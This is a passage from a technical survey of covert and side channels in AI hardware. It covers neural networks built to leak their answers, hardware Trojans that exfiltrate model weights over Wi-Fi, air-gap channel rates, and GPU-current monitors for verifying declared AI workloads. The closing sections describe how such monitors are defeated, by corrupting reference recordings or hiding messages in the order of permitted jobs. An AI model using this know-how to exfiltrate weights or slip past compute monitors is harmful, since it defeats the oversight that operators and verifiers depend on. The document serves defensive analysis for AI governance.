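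Gu and colleagues measured this time from outside by picking up emissions from the circuits that regulate the processor's voltage, the same effect that Sehatbakhsh and colleagues had studied in laptops. They tested two small NVIDIA computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson AGX Xavier, running the networks on the CPU in some tests and on the GPU in others. The receiver was a loop antenna 25 centimetres away, connected to a software-defined radio that costs about $25. The networks classified handwritten digits, small photographs and spoken words, each into ten categories.

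The eavesdropper's estimate of the running time was off by at most 11 milliseconds, less than the gap between neighbouring categories. Gu and colleagues report that he identified the network's answer 100% of the time, on both devices and with both types of processor.

They obtained this figure under favourable conditions and do not state how many inputs it covers. They could not tell whether the processor was busy when the antenna was more than 70 centimetres away. They also report no tests with other programs running on the device, which would keep the processor busy for reasons unrelated to the network's answer. The eavesdropper learns that answer even when it is wrong, and the hostile photograph network was right about 82% of the time.

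A customer who tested these networks would have little reason to suspect them. The hostile network classified 81.9% of photographs correctly, and an ordinary one 82.6%. On digits, the hostile network was slightly better. On spoken words it scored 83% against 69%, but the ordinary network was probably badly trained, so this comparison doesn't show whether the hostile design reduces accuracy. The hostile networks also took up less memory than the ordinary ones. They contain no malicious code for antivirus software to find, because a network is a data file and every calculation in it helps to classify the input.

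The supplier chose how each answer would affect the chip's activity, but unlike an ordinary sender, he cannot choose the message, because the customer's inputs determine which answers the device leaks. With ten categories, the device leaks at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits per input.

### Model weights inside Wi-Fi transmissions

*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) considers how to steal a model's weights from a chip that contains both an AI accelerator and a Wi-Fi radio. The company that designs the chip, or the factory that makes it, adds a hardware Trojan that copies the weights from memory to the radio. The owner then loads a confidential model and uses the device normally, while someone within Wi-Fi range listens.

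Every Wi-Fi transmission, or frame, opens with a fixed pattern that helps the receiver detect the frame and synchronise with it. The Trojan alters this pattern slightly so that each frame carries one byte of the weights. An ordinary receiver discards the pattern after synchronising, and the alteration the researchers chose did not increase its error rate in their tests. The eavesdropper's receiver keeps the pattern and extracts the byte.

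This is a covert channel even though the radio exists to communicate, because Wi-Fi carries its data in the rest of the frame and its designers did not intend small variations in the opening pattern to carry any. Cankaya and colleagues' prover similarly hides data in the polarisation of light in an optical fibre.

The prototype consisted of two software-defined radio boards, one for the victim and one for the eavesdropper. The victim's board had no room for an AI accelerator, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside. They demonstrated the radio channel, but not the theft of weights from a working accelerator. The Trojan used about 1% more of the board's logic, but this figure covers only the radio circuits, not the connection to an accelerator's memory.

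Barbaza and colleagues calculated the leak rate rather than measuring it. If the device sends full-length frames without a break, it leaks 3,105 bytes per second, or about 25,000 bits. Shorter frames would increase the rate, but the leak stops whenever the device stops transmitting.

| Model | Size | Time to send one copy |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (handwritten digits), 8-bit weights | 0.06 MB | 20 seconds |
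| LeNet-5, 32-bit weights | 0.25 MB | 79 seconds |
| YOLO11n (finding objects in images) | 10.5 MB | 56 minutes |
| Network for recognising gestures | 17.0 MB | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| MobileNetV3-Large (image recognition) | 21.9 MB | 1 hour 58 minutes |

At the same rate, a language model with a billion 16-bit weights would take about a week.

One copy may not be enough, because radio noise changes some of the bits. When the signal was 30 decibels above the noise, the eavesdropper misread fewer than one bit in 100 million, and a single copy of any of these models worked as well as the original. At 20 decibels, roughly the minimum for reliable fast Wi-Fi, he misread about 7 bits in 10,000, or about 120,000 bits in MobileNetV3-Large. This network begins to lose accuracy with fewer than 18 wrong bits, an error rate below one in 10 million. Errors do so much damage because the models store most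 weights as floating-point numbers, where a single wrong bit in the exponent can make a small weight enormous. LeNet-5 with 8-bit weights, which have no exponents, still worked at the higher error rate.

The Trojan sends the weights repeatedly so the eavesdropper can correct errors by majority vote on each bit. At 20 decibels, three copies were enough for the 32-bit version of LeNet-5, and nine were enough for every model. Nine copies of MobileNetV3-Large would take almost 18 hours, so the paper's claim that the Trojan can leak the largest model within two hours holds only for a strong signal.

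Barbaza and colleagues write that a side-channel attacker possesses the device and steals the model by querying, probing or measuring the device. In their own attack, the device leaks the model while it operates, and the attacker only has to be within range.

The two kinds of attack differ in who shaped the signal. BarraCUDA used emissions that nobody had designed to be readable, while the Trojan's maker designs both the signal and the receiver. Physical access does not separate them. ModelSpy reconstructed network architectures from metres away without touching or querying the victim's machine, and the Trojan requires someone to alter the chip before the victim buys it, which is a harder kind of access for most attackers to get.

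### Leaks that only their maker can read

The idea of building a leak into a chip's power draw goes back to 2009, when Lin, Kasper and colleagues, in *Trojan Side Channels*, proposed a small circuit that makes the power draw depend on the encryption key. A Trojan that sends the key through the chip's output pins is easy to notice. The researchers assumed that the chip was already well protected against power analysis, so an attacker could not get the key without the Trojan.

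A simple version of this circuit would be risky for its maker, because a laboratory testing chips for leakage might find it and other attackers could use it. The researchers therefore combined the key with something that only the maker knows. One version uses a long pattern of bits that looks random, and another uses a particular choice of bits from the text that the chip encrypts. To everyone else, the extra variation in power draw looks like noise.

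The maker recovers the key with a form of correlation power analysis, using his secret to make the predictions. If the circuit uses 16 bits of the text, a tester trying to do the same has to find the right bits in the right order among about 2¹¹⁰ possibilities. Lin and colleagues tested a version of this circuit with 20,000 traces from an FPGA (a chip with reconfigurable circuits) running part of the AES cipher.

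For the design with the random-looking pattern, Lin and colleagues explain how a tester who can set the key might find the Trojan by changing one bit of the key and comparing the average power draw before and after. The tester could then reconstruct the pattern and read the leak intended for the Trojan's maker. Lin and colleagues also note that a stronger leak is easier for everyone to detect, and they left experiments on detectability to later work.

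In *MOLES*, Lin, Burleson and Paar (2009) designed a similar circuit with fewer than 50 logic gates. They added it to an AES circuit in a model of a 45-nanometre manufacturing process and reported that it could leak several bits at a power below the chip's own noise, as the Shannon–Hartley formula allows.

Researchers at Tallinn University of Technology later made a prototype chip, described in *A Side-Channel Hardware Trojan in 65nm CMOS with 2µW precision*, to show what a rogue insider at a chip factory could do. Others avoided adding circuits, because an inspector who photographs the chip's layers can spot extra gates. In *The First Thorough Side-Channel Hardware Trojan*, Ender, Ghandali and colleagues (2017) altered a chip that had provably secure protection against power analysis, without adding or removing a gate. The chip leaks its key only after someone triggers the Trojan.

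A Trojan can help an attacker recover a key without leaking the key itself. *Intentional and Unintentional Side-Channels in Embedded Systems* (Becker, 2014) describes one that leaks the random numbers a chip uses for masking. An observer who knows these numbers can undo the masking and attack the chip as if it were unprotected. A tester who checks whether the emission depends on the key may miss the Trojan, because the masks are random and independent of the key.

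### The typewriters in the Moscow embassy

The attacks on AI systems by Gu and colleagues and by Barbaza and colleagues are laboratory demonstrations, and neither paper describes a real theft of a model or its outputs this way. For hardware Trojans in general, Becker wrote in 2014 that there was only anecdotal evidence that governments had used them. The bugged typewriters that US staff found in 1984, an older kind of equipment, are much better documented. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), an official NSA history, gives a detailed account of the search, code-named GUNMAN.

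In 1983, the United States learned that another country had found a sophisticated Soviet bug in its embassy's equipment. The NSA then secretly replaced most of the electronic equipment in the US embassy in Moscow and shipped the old machines home to X-ray them. On 23 July 1984, a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter, and his X-rays of the keyboard revealed a bug. Six of the 44 typewriters in the shipment contained one. Searches found seven more in Moscow and three in the Leningrad consulate.

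The earliest of these machines had left for Moscow in October 1976, so the Soviets had probably been reading embassy documents for about eight years. Maneki thinks Soviet intelligence most likely installed the bugs while customs officials held the typewriters.

A Selectric prints with a ball that turns and tilts to bring the right character to the paper. Metal arms move the ball, using a different combination for each character. The Soviets replaced six of the arms with non-magnetic copies that had strong magnets in their tips. Sensors inside a hollow metal bar detected the moving magnets, and a transmitter in the same bar sent the results by radio, using part of the typewriter's mechanism as an antenna.

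The typists, like the people who spoke near the carved Great Seal, did not know that a bug was transmitting their words. The typewriter bug recorded each key press in four bits, which can distinguish only 16 values, so different characters had to share a code. NSA analysts used the laws of probability to work out how the Soviets probably recovered the text. The bug also missed spaces and hyphens, because they did not move the ball.

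NSA's engineers told Maneki that the bug used neither sound nor timing, so the explanation *Discover* magazine printed when the story became public in 1985 was wrong. According to the magazine, a listening device in the room could record the typing, and a computer could work out the text from the sounds because the ball takes a different time to reach each letter. That method would have needed no change to the typewriter.

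### The test of arrangement

In these machines, a channel is covert if the emission would be less informative had nobody arranged it, and otherwise it is a side channel. This test is more useful than asking whether anyone is transmitting, which is unclear when the customer who runs the hostile network isn't trying to send anything and the supplier may be thousands of miles away. Whoever arranged a covert channel is responsible for the sending, however long ago they did so.

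Becker simulated one step of the AES cipher with and without a Trojan, using a type of circuit designed to resist power analysis. The Trojan added no transistors and altered only the doping of a few existing ones, meaning the impurities that determine how they behave.

An attack designed to exploit the Trojan identified the correct key, with a correlation of up to 0.997, but failed when the Trojan was absent. This leak existed only because someone had arranged it, so it is a covert channel. A standard power analysis attack also found the key during one short part of the computation, but it worked equally well with and without the Trojan, so that leak is a side channel. A chip's power draw can therefore contain both a side channel and a covert channel. The simulated traces contained no measurement noise, so both attacks would be harder on a real chip.

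The table applies the test to the other cases and to the magazine's mistaken theory.

| Case | Who arranged it | What an observer would get otherwise | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with one model per category | The supplier | A running time that hardly depends on the answer | Covert channel |
| Weights in Wi-Fi frames | The chip's designer or factory | The same opening pattern in every frame | Covert channel |
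| *Trojan Side Channels* and *MOLES* | The Trojan's maker | The power draw of a chip without the added circuit | Covert channel |
| Embassy typewriters | Soviet intelligence | No radio signal from the typing | Covert channel |
| *Discover*'s theory about the typewriters | Nobody | The same sounds | Side channel |

The test does not show whether a channel is harmful. Becker also used deliberate leaks to protect designs from theft. A company adds a small circuit that makes its design recognisable from the chip's power draw, and can then check whether a competitor's product contains a stolen copy. The circuit creates a covert channel with a protective purpose, much like Kuhn and Anderson's proposal to broadcast software licence numbers.

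An arrangement can also strengthen an existing leak. Some of the information would have escaped anyway, so only the increase is due to the arrangement. In principle, one can measure the increase by comparing the mutual information with and without the arrangement.

This requires an unaltered version for comparison, and the right choice is not always obvious. A chip with the Trojan of Ender and colleagues should be compared with the protected chip that the buyer should have received. By that standard the leak is deliberate, even though the chip may leak no more than an ordinary chip that never had any protection. But if a designer simply leaves the protection out, the classification depends on his motive. The chip has a side channel if he wanted to save money and a covert channel if he wanted an accomplice to be able to read the key, although the chip and its emission are identical in both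 cases.

A network built to leak is also hard to tell apart from an ordinary one. Some ordinary networks also stop early to save computation, and *GATEBLEED* showed that an observer can exploit this. A supplier might chain yes-or-no models together just to save computation and produce the same network that Gu and colleagues designed to leak. Only evidence about the supplier, such as messages or a receiver near the customer's device, would show whether the leak was deliberate.

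## How surveys compile covert-channel demonstrations

Researchers have made computers send data by sound, light, heat, vibration, magnetic fields, radio and mains power. Surveys collect these demonstrations, and people planning defences for AI hardware can use the lists to decide which channels matter. Most lists give little more than a distance and a data rate for each channel. The same column may mix rates achieved by malicious software on an ordinary PC, rates achieved by purpose-built transmitters, and untested estimates.

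### Sorting by mechanism or by medium

Surveys of network covert channels usually keep the Orange Book's division into storage and timing channels. In *Pattern-Based Survey and Categorization of Network Covert Channel Techniques* (2015), Wendzel, Zander and colleagues analysed 109 techniques from 1987 to 2013 for hiding messages in network traffic. Many of the techniques shared the same basic idea, so they were able to group them into 11 patterns, four of which covered 69.7% of the techniques.

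*A survey of timing channels and countermeasures* (Biswas, Ghosal and Nagaraja, 2017) counts both the gaps between packets and the time a cryptographic module takes to access a resource as timing channels. The survey therefore groups covert channels with side channels, because delays in a cryptographic module are better known for helping eavesdroppers who have no accomplice.

Surveys of covert channels between air-gapped computers sort them by physical medium. Carrara and Adams (2016), in *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels*, introduced air-gap covert channels as a separate class. Carrara's thesis, *Air-Gap Covert Channels* (2016), focuses on "out-of-band" channels, which link isolated machines in breach of a security policy without physical changes to either machine. He lists six media (sound, light, seismic vibration, magnetism, heat and radio)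 and also sorts channels by the hardware the sender and receiver need. His definition excludes purpose-built transmitters, so every channel he counts is one that malware might create with stock hardware.

The number of media varies by paper and by date. Many of the demonstrations come from Mordechai Guri's laboratory at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, and the laboratory's reviews of earlier work grew as it discovered new channels. *BitWhisper* (2015) lists sound, light and electromagnetic emissions, and adds heat. *DiskFiltration* (2016) keeps these four but divides sound into channels with and without loudspeakers. *ODINI* (2018) and *MAGNETO* (2018) add magnetic fields as a fifth medium. *A Review of Various Attack Methods on Air-Gapped Systems* (2020) and *COVID-bit* (2022) list electric channels as a sixth, and *SmartAttack* (2025) lists vibration separately.

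These categories overlap. Light is electromagnetic, and so is radiated heat, as *BitWhisper* points out. One component can also transmit through several media. Kuhn and Anderson sent radio signals from a monitor, and other researchers have used screens to transmit by light. In *PIXHELL Attack*, Guri (2024) used the faint whine of a screen's electronics to send data over 2 metres. An organisation that bans loudspeakers to create an "audio gap" may therefore still have screens that can transmit by sound.

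*A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) separates air-gap attacks from side-channel attacks much as Anderson does. But it also searches the side-channel literature for media that a sender could use, because an emission that leaks information may also carry a deliberate signal.

### One distance for a whole class

In *VisiSploit*, Guri, Hasson and colleagues (2016) hid images on a computer screen so that people did not notice them but a camera could recover them. They tested the method on 40 volunteers, who knew the screen contained something and reported when they could see it. They summarised the field in a small table to compare their channel with earlier ones.

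| Method | Effective distance |
|---|---|
| Electromagnetic | About 5–10 m |
| Acoustic | About 15 m |
| Thermal | 40 cm |
| Optical | Line of sight |
| *VisiSploit* | About 1–8 m |

The table omits rates, error rates and receivers, and its distances do not describe the classes well. The electromagnetic row cites Kuhn and Anderson, whose receiver had displayed shapes hidden in a screen image from rooms more than 20 metres away. The thermal row's 40 centimetres comes from *BitWhisper* alone, whose receiver was the temperature sensors inside a neighbouring PC. Park and colleagues note that a thermal camera can detect temperature changes from more than 10 metres, so the shorter distance is a limit of that receiver rather than of heat as a medium. The optical row includes "shoulder surfing", in which someone watches a user enter a password and no one deliberately sends a signal.

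Park and colleagues give more detail, in a table with a separate row for each of 16 types of channel. Each row shows a distance and the time needed to send 256 bits, a common length for an encryption key. But the table presents some maximum distances as minimums. According to the text, radio signals from a USB connection reach at most 1 metre and the thermal channel works only within 40 centimetres. The table lists these distances as ">1" and ">40 cm".

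Some of the times in the table are also doubtful. According to the text, a hard drive's indicator light can send up to 120 bits per second to a phone camera and 4,000 to an optical sensor. At those rates, 256 bits would take about 2 seconds and 0.06 seconds respectively, but the table gives 10 to 100 seconds.

Two surveys can also correctly report different rates for the same channel. For power lines, Park and colleagues give 10 bits per second and MIRI gives 1,000. Both rates come from PowerHammer, which tested the channel with its sensor in different places.

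### MIRI's seven classes

MIRI's May 2026 post reports a three-week search for every physical path by which data could bypass the monitors on a data centre's network links. It suits AI hardware better than surveys of office PCs do, because it considers an operator who can hide equipment in the racks. For the same reason, many of its figures come from purpose-built transmitters.

The electromagnetic class includes radio and light. Its main radio example, BitJabber, used stock hardware. The class also covers optical fibre, which is less than a millimetre thick, so an operator could hide it inside almost any solid object. Commercial instruments also use fibre to detect vibration over several kilometres.

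MIRI expects that optimised equipment could send megabits per second through such a sensor, based on a calculation rather than a demonstration. In its post, MIRI quotes a bandwidth of 50 kHz and infers a signal-to-noise ratio of about 25 decibels for a sound source 2 metres away. Direct contact with the fibre would avoid another 30 decibels of loss. Under the Shannon–Hartley formula, these figures give about 0.4 megabits per second without contact and 0.9 with it, so several megabits per second would require a wider band.

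MIRI cites 2017 work by Jiang and Wright on sending data through air as sound. They used purpose-built ultrasonic transducers, which convert electrical signals into sound or back again. The reported rates are 800,000 bits per second at 0.7 metres and 180,000 at 6 metres.

Ordinary AI servers don't need such a transducer, so malware would have to use components that already make noise. Carrara sent hundreds of bits per second between unmodified laptops, desktops and mobile devices without people noticing, and thousands when nobody was near enough to hear. For PCs without loudspeakers, Park and colleagues list rates of up to 50 bits per second from the power supply and 900 bits per hour from a cooling fan.

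The highest measured rate in MIRI's survey is 17.37 million bits per second, which Lawry and colleagues reportedly sent as sound through 63.5 millimetres of steel in 2013. Other teams sent 2 million bits per second through 50 millimetres of aluminium, and 19,200 across two thin steel plates with 10 centimetres of fluid between them. All three experiments used purpose-built transducers, attached with coupling gel to clean, flat surfaces. A signal between two racks would have to cross joints, bolts and perhaps a concrete floor. The nearest equivalent on stock hardware uses the vibration of a PC's fan, and Park and colleagues put its rate at about 0.5 bits per second.

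MIRI has no measurement of sound travelling along a cooling-water pipe, which is the most important path and the one a prover would want to use. Its best figure for sound in cooling water, 4 million bits per second, comes from an experiment that it cites through another paper. In that experiment, the signal crossed a layer of water between two layers of steel, as if passing through a pipe from one side to the other.

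Household adapters already send network data over power lines. MIRI treats several megabits per second as the least a purpose-built transmitter could achieve. For software on stock hardware, it gives only PowerHammer's rate.

The sixth class is electrical conduction through the coolant itself. MIRI puts its capacity at hundreds of thousands of bits per second or more, but describes this as an order-of-magnitude estimate that nobody has independently verified. The calculation treats 2 metres of treated water, with a cross-section of 1 square centimetre, as a resistor of 20 million ohms. Over a bandwidth of 100 kHz, thermal noise in this resistor is about 200 microvolts. A signal of 10 millivolts has about 2,500 times as much power as the noise, so the capacity is

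C = 100,000 × log₂(1 + 2,500) ≈ 1.1 million bits per second

The post gives 1.5 million, which is a small error. The bandwidth is more doubtful. Metal near the pipe stores some of the charge, and this stray capacitance smooths out fast signals. With a resistance of 20 million ohms, a bandwidth of 100 kHz implies a stray capacitance of only 0.08 picofarads, but the input of an ordinary amplifier typically has more than ten times that. With 10 picofarads, the same method gives a bandwidth of about 800 Hz and a capacity of about 15,000 bits per second. MIRI acknowledges that higher capacitance would lower the result.

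The last class is physical access, such as smuggling a flash drive or planting a bug in a rack. At its top speed, BitJabber would take about ten months to send the contents of a one-terabyte drive.

### Magnetic and thermal channels

MIRI sets aside magnetic, thermal, radioactive and gravitational-wave channels because it considers their data rates inherently low. Magnetic channels are the most interesting of these because their signals can pass through a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. Metal blocks rapidly changing magnetic fields much better than slowly changing ones. In an experiment that MIRI cites, a centimetre of copper let fields through about equally well at all frequencies below 200 Hz, but blocked them completely by 100 kHz.

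*ODINI* used the load on a computer's processor to create a magnetic field. MIRI's post gives its rate as 40 bits per second at 1.5 metres through a Faraday cage. For *MAGNETO*, which sent data to a smartphone, the post gives 5 bits per second at 12.5 centimetres through a shielded bag. Park and colleagues list transmission times that imply almost the same rates, about 43 and 5 bits per second.

A purpose-built coil might transmit faster. With a bandwidth of 200 Hz and an SNR of 20 decibels, the Shannon–Hartley formula gives about 1,300 bits per second. This is still slow, but over 30 times the rate reported for *ODINI*.

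At *ODINI*'s 40 bits per second, Millen's 512-bit key would take 13 seconds to send, while a model with a billion 16-bit weights would take nearly 13 years. Park and colleagues give a maximum of 8 bits per hour for heat passing between neighbouring PCs. At that rate, the key would take 64 hours.

### The demonstrations side by side

The table lists the main figures and the kind of evidence that supports each one. "Stock" and "purpose-built" refer to the sender's equipment in an experiment.

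| Medium | Sender's equipment | Receiver | Distance | Bits per second | Errors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Desktop memory | Antenna | Through a 15 cm wall | 100,000 | 0.3–0.5% | Stock |
| Light | Hard-drive indicator | Optical sensor | Line of sight | Up to 4,000 | Not given | Stock |
| Light | Screen brightness | Camera | Up to 9 m | 5–10 | Not given | Stock |
| Infrared light | Security camera | Camera | Tens of metres | 20 | Not given | Stock |
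| Vibration in optical fibre | Hidden vibrating device | Fibre sensor | Not given | About 1 million | None calculated | Calculation |
| Sound in air | Ultrasonic transducer | Ultrasonic transducer | 0.7 m | 800,000 | Not given | Purpose-built |
| Sound in air | PC power supply | Smartphone | Up to 5 m | Up to 50 | Not given | Stock |
| Sound in air | PC fan | Smartphone | Up to 8 m | 0.25 | Not given | Stock |
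| Sound in solids | Ultrasonic transducer | Ultrasonic transducer | 63.5 mm of steel | 17.37 million | Not given | Purpose-built |
| Vibration in solids | PC fan | Motion sensor | About 2 m | 0.5 | Not given | Stock |
| Sound in coolant | Ultrasonic transducer | Ultrasonic transducer | Across steel, water and steel | 4 million | Not given | Purpose-built |
| Power line | Desktop processor | Clamp on its cable | At the PC | 1,000 | None found | Stock |
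| Power line | Desktop processor | Clamp in electrical panel | Within a building | 10 | 4.2% | Stock |
| Current in coolant | Hidden transmitter | Sensitive amplifier | 2 m | Hundreds of thousands | None calculated | Unverified calculation |
| Magnetic field | PC processor | Magnetic sensor | 1–1.5 m | 40 | Not given | Stock |
| Magnetic field | PC processor | Smartphone | 12.5 cm | 5 | Not given | Stock |
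| Heat | PC | Neighbouring PC | 40 cm | 0.002 | Not given | Stock |

For sound in air, the purpose-built transmitter is 16,000 times as fast as the PC power supply. In solids, the transducer is about 35 million times as fast as the fan. Malware that arrives over a network or on a USB stick can use only the channels in rows marked "stock". A data centre's operator might use any of them, but the purpose-built ones need hidden hardware that an inspector could find.

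Without error rates, readers cannot tell from the table how much information a channel delivers. A channel with many errors delivers far less than its nominal rate, as GSMem did through a wall.

### Is the list of channels finite?

MIRI claims that the number of independent channels is finite and that a defender can cover all of them. It acknowledges that this is a strong claim and invites criticism. The claim is plausible for media, because information has to leave a rack on something physical and there are few candidates: electromagnetic fields, currents, vibration, heat, particles and moving objects. Every medium added to the air-gap lists since 2015 falls either in one of MIRI's seven classes or among the slow channels that MIRI sets aside, so the growth of those lists doesn't contradict the claim. *PIXHELL*, for example, demonstrated a new source of sound, but sound in air was already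 on the list.

The list is complete partly by definition, though, because "physical access" can cover anything a person carries in or out. Some paths combine several media. A rack's workload affects the temperature of the coolant that leaves it, and the building's control system may record that temperature and send it over an ordinary network. Such a channel would be slow, but a defender who checked one medium at a time could miss it.

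A finite number of media can also provide many paths. MIRI calculates that a power cable could carry 10,000 bits per second through a filter that leaves a 10 kHz band open, if the signal there is as strong as the noise. A unit of eight racks has 64 such cables, which together could carry 640,000 bits per second. Each extra cable adds capacity without adding a medium, so a defender who wants to limit total capacity has to count cables, pipes and gaps in the enclosure as well as media.

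### Published successes and working conditions

Surveys share the biases of the papers they collect. Researchers seldom publish channels that failed, so a survey cannot show what fraction of attempts succeed. Nearly all the channels in the table by Park and colleagues come from Guri's laboratory, so there are few independent checks. In one such check, the BitJabber team tested GSMem and found far more errors than its inventors had.

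Survey tables also favour results obtained under the best conditions. Park and colleagues assume that the malware is already on the machine and that nothing interferes with the signal. They acknowledge that attackers often get considerably less speed and range in practice, and they plan to recreate the attacks to measure the difference.

The published figures are therefore probably higher than what malware would achieve in a particular room. A skilled attacker may still be able to exceed them, because a demonstration only shows that a channel can carry at least that much. BitJabber, for example, was 300 times as fast as GSMem, which had used the same kind of component five years earlier.

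None of these surveys gives a rate measured in a working hall of GPU servers. Several channels depend on parts that a server may not have, such as a loudspeaker, a keyboard or a screen. Hard-drive noise can't be used on a machine with solid-state drives, as Park and colleagues note. Fans, indicator lights and security cameras are common in data centres, but the noise of hundreds of other fans could drown out a signal from one. However, an operator who controls the whole hall could make many machines transmit together. Guri tested this idea on a small scale, using several screens to increase the rate.

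The surveys can't show how often attackers use covert channels. Guri cites a report by the security company ESET on more than 15 publicly documented sets of attack tools for air-gapped networks, all of which moved data on USB devices. An attacker who can get a USB stick into and out of a building has little need for a slow acoustic channel. But ESET could count only attacks that someone had discovered and made public, and radio and sound transmissions leave no USB device for investigators to find.

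The rates also do not indicate how much a machine leaks when nobody is using it to signal. A PC's fan speeds up when the machine works harder, but none of the surveys estimates what a listener could learn from that.

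## Whether a monitor can tell leakage from signalling

A server fan may speed up and slow down because of the machine's ordinary work or because someone is using it to send a message, and a microphone records the same sound in both cases. Leakage tests such as TVLA can show that an emission depends on what the machine is processing, but not whether anyone created that dependence deliberately.

The pattern of a signal is a weak clue too. Compressing and encrypting a message makes its bits look almost random, and under the square-root law a sender can transmit some of them at a power that a warden can't distinguish from noise. Ordinary AI work is very regular. A training run, for example, repeats the same cycle of calculations thousands of times. *ODINI*, from Guri's laboratory, notes that many ordinary programs also vary the processor's load. It therefore predicts many false alarms, both from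 software that watches for suspicious load patterns and from sensors that watch the magnetic field.

A monitor therefore needs to know what the machine was supposed to be doing, as well as what it emitted.

### Leakage that helps a verifier

Under an agreement that limits AI training, a data centre's operator would declare what each GPU is doing, and the GPU's built-in sensors could help a verifier check these declarations. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recognised training with about 98% accuracy from nine readings, each taken once per second. But the operator's software reports these readings, so a dishonest operator could invent them or replay old ones.

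In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cable of an H200, a data centre GPU. A verifier could own such a probe. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program sorted the traces into training, inference (running a trained model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models it had not been trained on. Training was identifiable mainly because the GPU briefly draws less power during the step that updates the weights.

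A verifier who uses the hardware's current to infer what type of work it is doing is exploiting a side channel. The operator can falsify a sensor reading without changing the computation, but he has to change the work to change the current. When Gargiulo and Kulp disguised training in four ways, the disguised training ran 28% to 69% slower. Their program caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even when its training data included no examples of the disguise being tested. It caught the fourth 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the weight update raised this to at least 98%.

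### A monitor that knows only permitted work

A verifier who relies on examples of forbidden work has to anticipate how an operator might disguise it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) avoids this by modelling the declared work and flagging everything else. It is the closest published experiment to a monitor for compromised compute. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200 while it was idle, running a small language model, training that model or doing non-AI work.

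The monitor works as follows:

1. Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each by 25 numbers, such as how the current's variation is spread over different frequencies. None of them depends on the overall size of the current.
2. He fitted a model called an isolation forest to windows of idle time and inference. It consists of 500 decision trees that split the data at random. A tree needs only a few splits to separate an unusual window from the rest, so unusual windows get high scores.
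3. He scored other recordings of declared work, made on a different day, and set a threshold that 5% of those windows exceeded.
4. In continuous use, the monitor scored a new window every second and raised an alarm when three out of five in a row exceeded the threshold.

The model had learned nothing about training, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. He also ran the monitor over a separate test day, with training hidden inside declared inference. It caught all 188 episodes he scored, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

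The false-alarm figure is weak evidence about inference, because the GPU ran inference for less than half an hour of those 8.8 hours. It was idle for the rest, and the one alarm came during idle time. Zero alarms in half an hour of inference is compatible with a true rate of up to about six an hour. Even at one alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

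The detection results have limits too. An alarm was already on when 47 of the 188 episodes began, so the median delay covers only the other 141. Kimpson did not adapt his disguises to the monitor, although a determined operator would. He also tested only one GPU running one small model.

Training a monitor on disguised examples can also cause false alarms. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's program from their data, with somewhat lower accuracy than they had reported, and applied it to his own recordings. The version trained on disguised examples caught all three runs of one disguise. But it also classified as training every window in which the language model was reading a prompt, which is a normal part of inference. The version trained without those examples made this mistake in only 2.4% of the windows, but it completely missed one of the disguised runs.

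### When the monitor fails silently

Kimpson's monitor depends on recordings of declared work, which he calls the reference. A verifier has to make these recordings on the operator's hardware, so a dishonest operator may try to corrupt them.

A verifier would notice some mistakes in the reference at once. When Kimpson left all idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time on the test day.

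In another test, he left idle time out of the recordings used to fit the model but kept it in those used to set the threshold. The model scored idle time as very unusual, which raised the threshold above the scores for training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. Someone could leave out idle time this way by honest mistake.

A dishonest operator can get a similar result by running training while the verifier records the reference. Kimpson simulated this by adding 18 windows of ordinary training to the 340 that set the threshold. That reduced detection of the best-hidden run to zero, again with no alarms on declared work.

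A verifier can test the monitor by running some training on purpose. This test exposes the mistake with idle time, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training windows, while the working one flagged them all. It does not expose the corrupt recordings, because with the 18 extra windows in the reference, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training while missing the hidden run. Kimpson therefore recommends testing with work that looks as much like the declared work as the hidden training would, and making the reference recordings under conditions where the operator cannot train.

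### A message inside permitted work

An alarm from this monitor means only that the GPU did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged every window of a run that calculated training updates but discarded them, so no model learned anything.

Malicious software that signals with bursts of pointless computation would probably set off the alarm as well, because no declaration includes them. The verifier would then know that something undeclared had run, but not that it was sending a message.

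A sender who hides the message in the order of permitted jobs would be harder to catch, because the monitor scores each window separately and does not check whether idle time and inference come in a plausible order. At one bit per five-second window, Millen's 512-bit key would take 43 minutes to send.

Kimpson did not test this. Frequent switching might reveal the sender, since the only inference windows the monitor flagged were the first ones of each run. To check the order, a verifier would also need to know when users' requests arrived and how the machine should have scheduled them.

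### Statistical tests for covert channels

Other researchers have tried to detect the signalling itself. Much of this work concerns thermal channels inside a processor, in which a sender on one core warms a neighbouring core and a receiver reads that core's temperature sensor. *Detection of and Countermeasure against Thermal Covert Channel in Many-core Systems* reports an average detection rate of 97%, and *Detection of Thermal Covert Channel Attacks Based on Classification of Components* reports an accuracy of 99%.

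*Enhanced Detection of Thermal Covert Channel Attacks in Multicore Processors* (Dhananjay, Pavlidis and colleagues, 2024) showed how much a detection rate can depend on the program the sender runs. An existing method looked for strong rhythms in a core's instruction rate, on the assumption that a sender would run demanding programs. The researchers simulated a four-core processor with a sender that ran an undemanding program. At a threshold that kept false alarms below 2%, the method caught none of the transmissions. When the researchers lowered the threshold enough to catch them all, the method also flagged 95% of the honest runs.

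They then measured how abruptly the workload changed from one moment to the next. This detected every transmission, with a false-alarm rate below 2%. The method worked because their sender switched its program on and off at regular intervals, and the researchers did not test a sender that switched at irregular ones.

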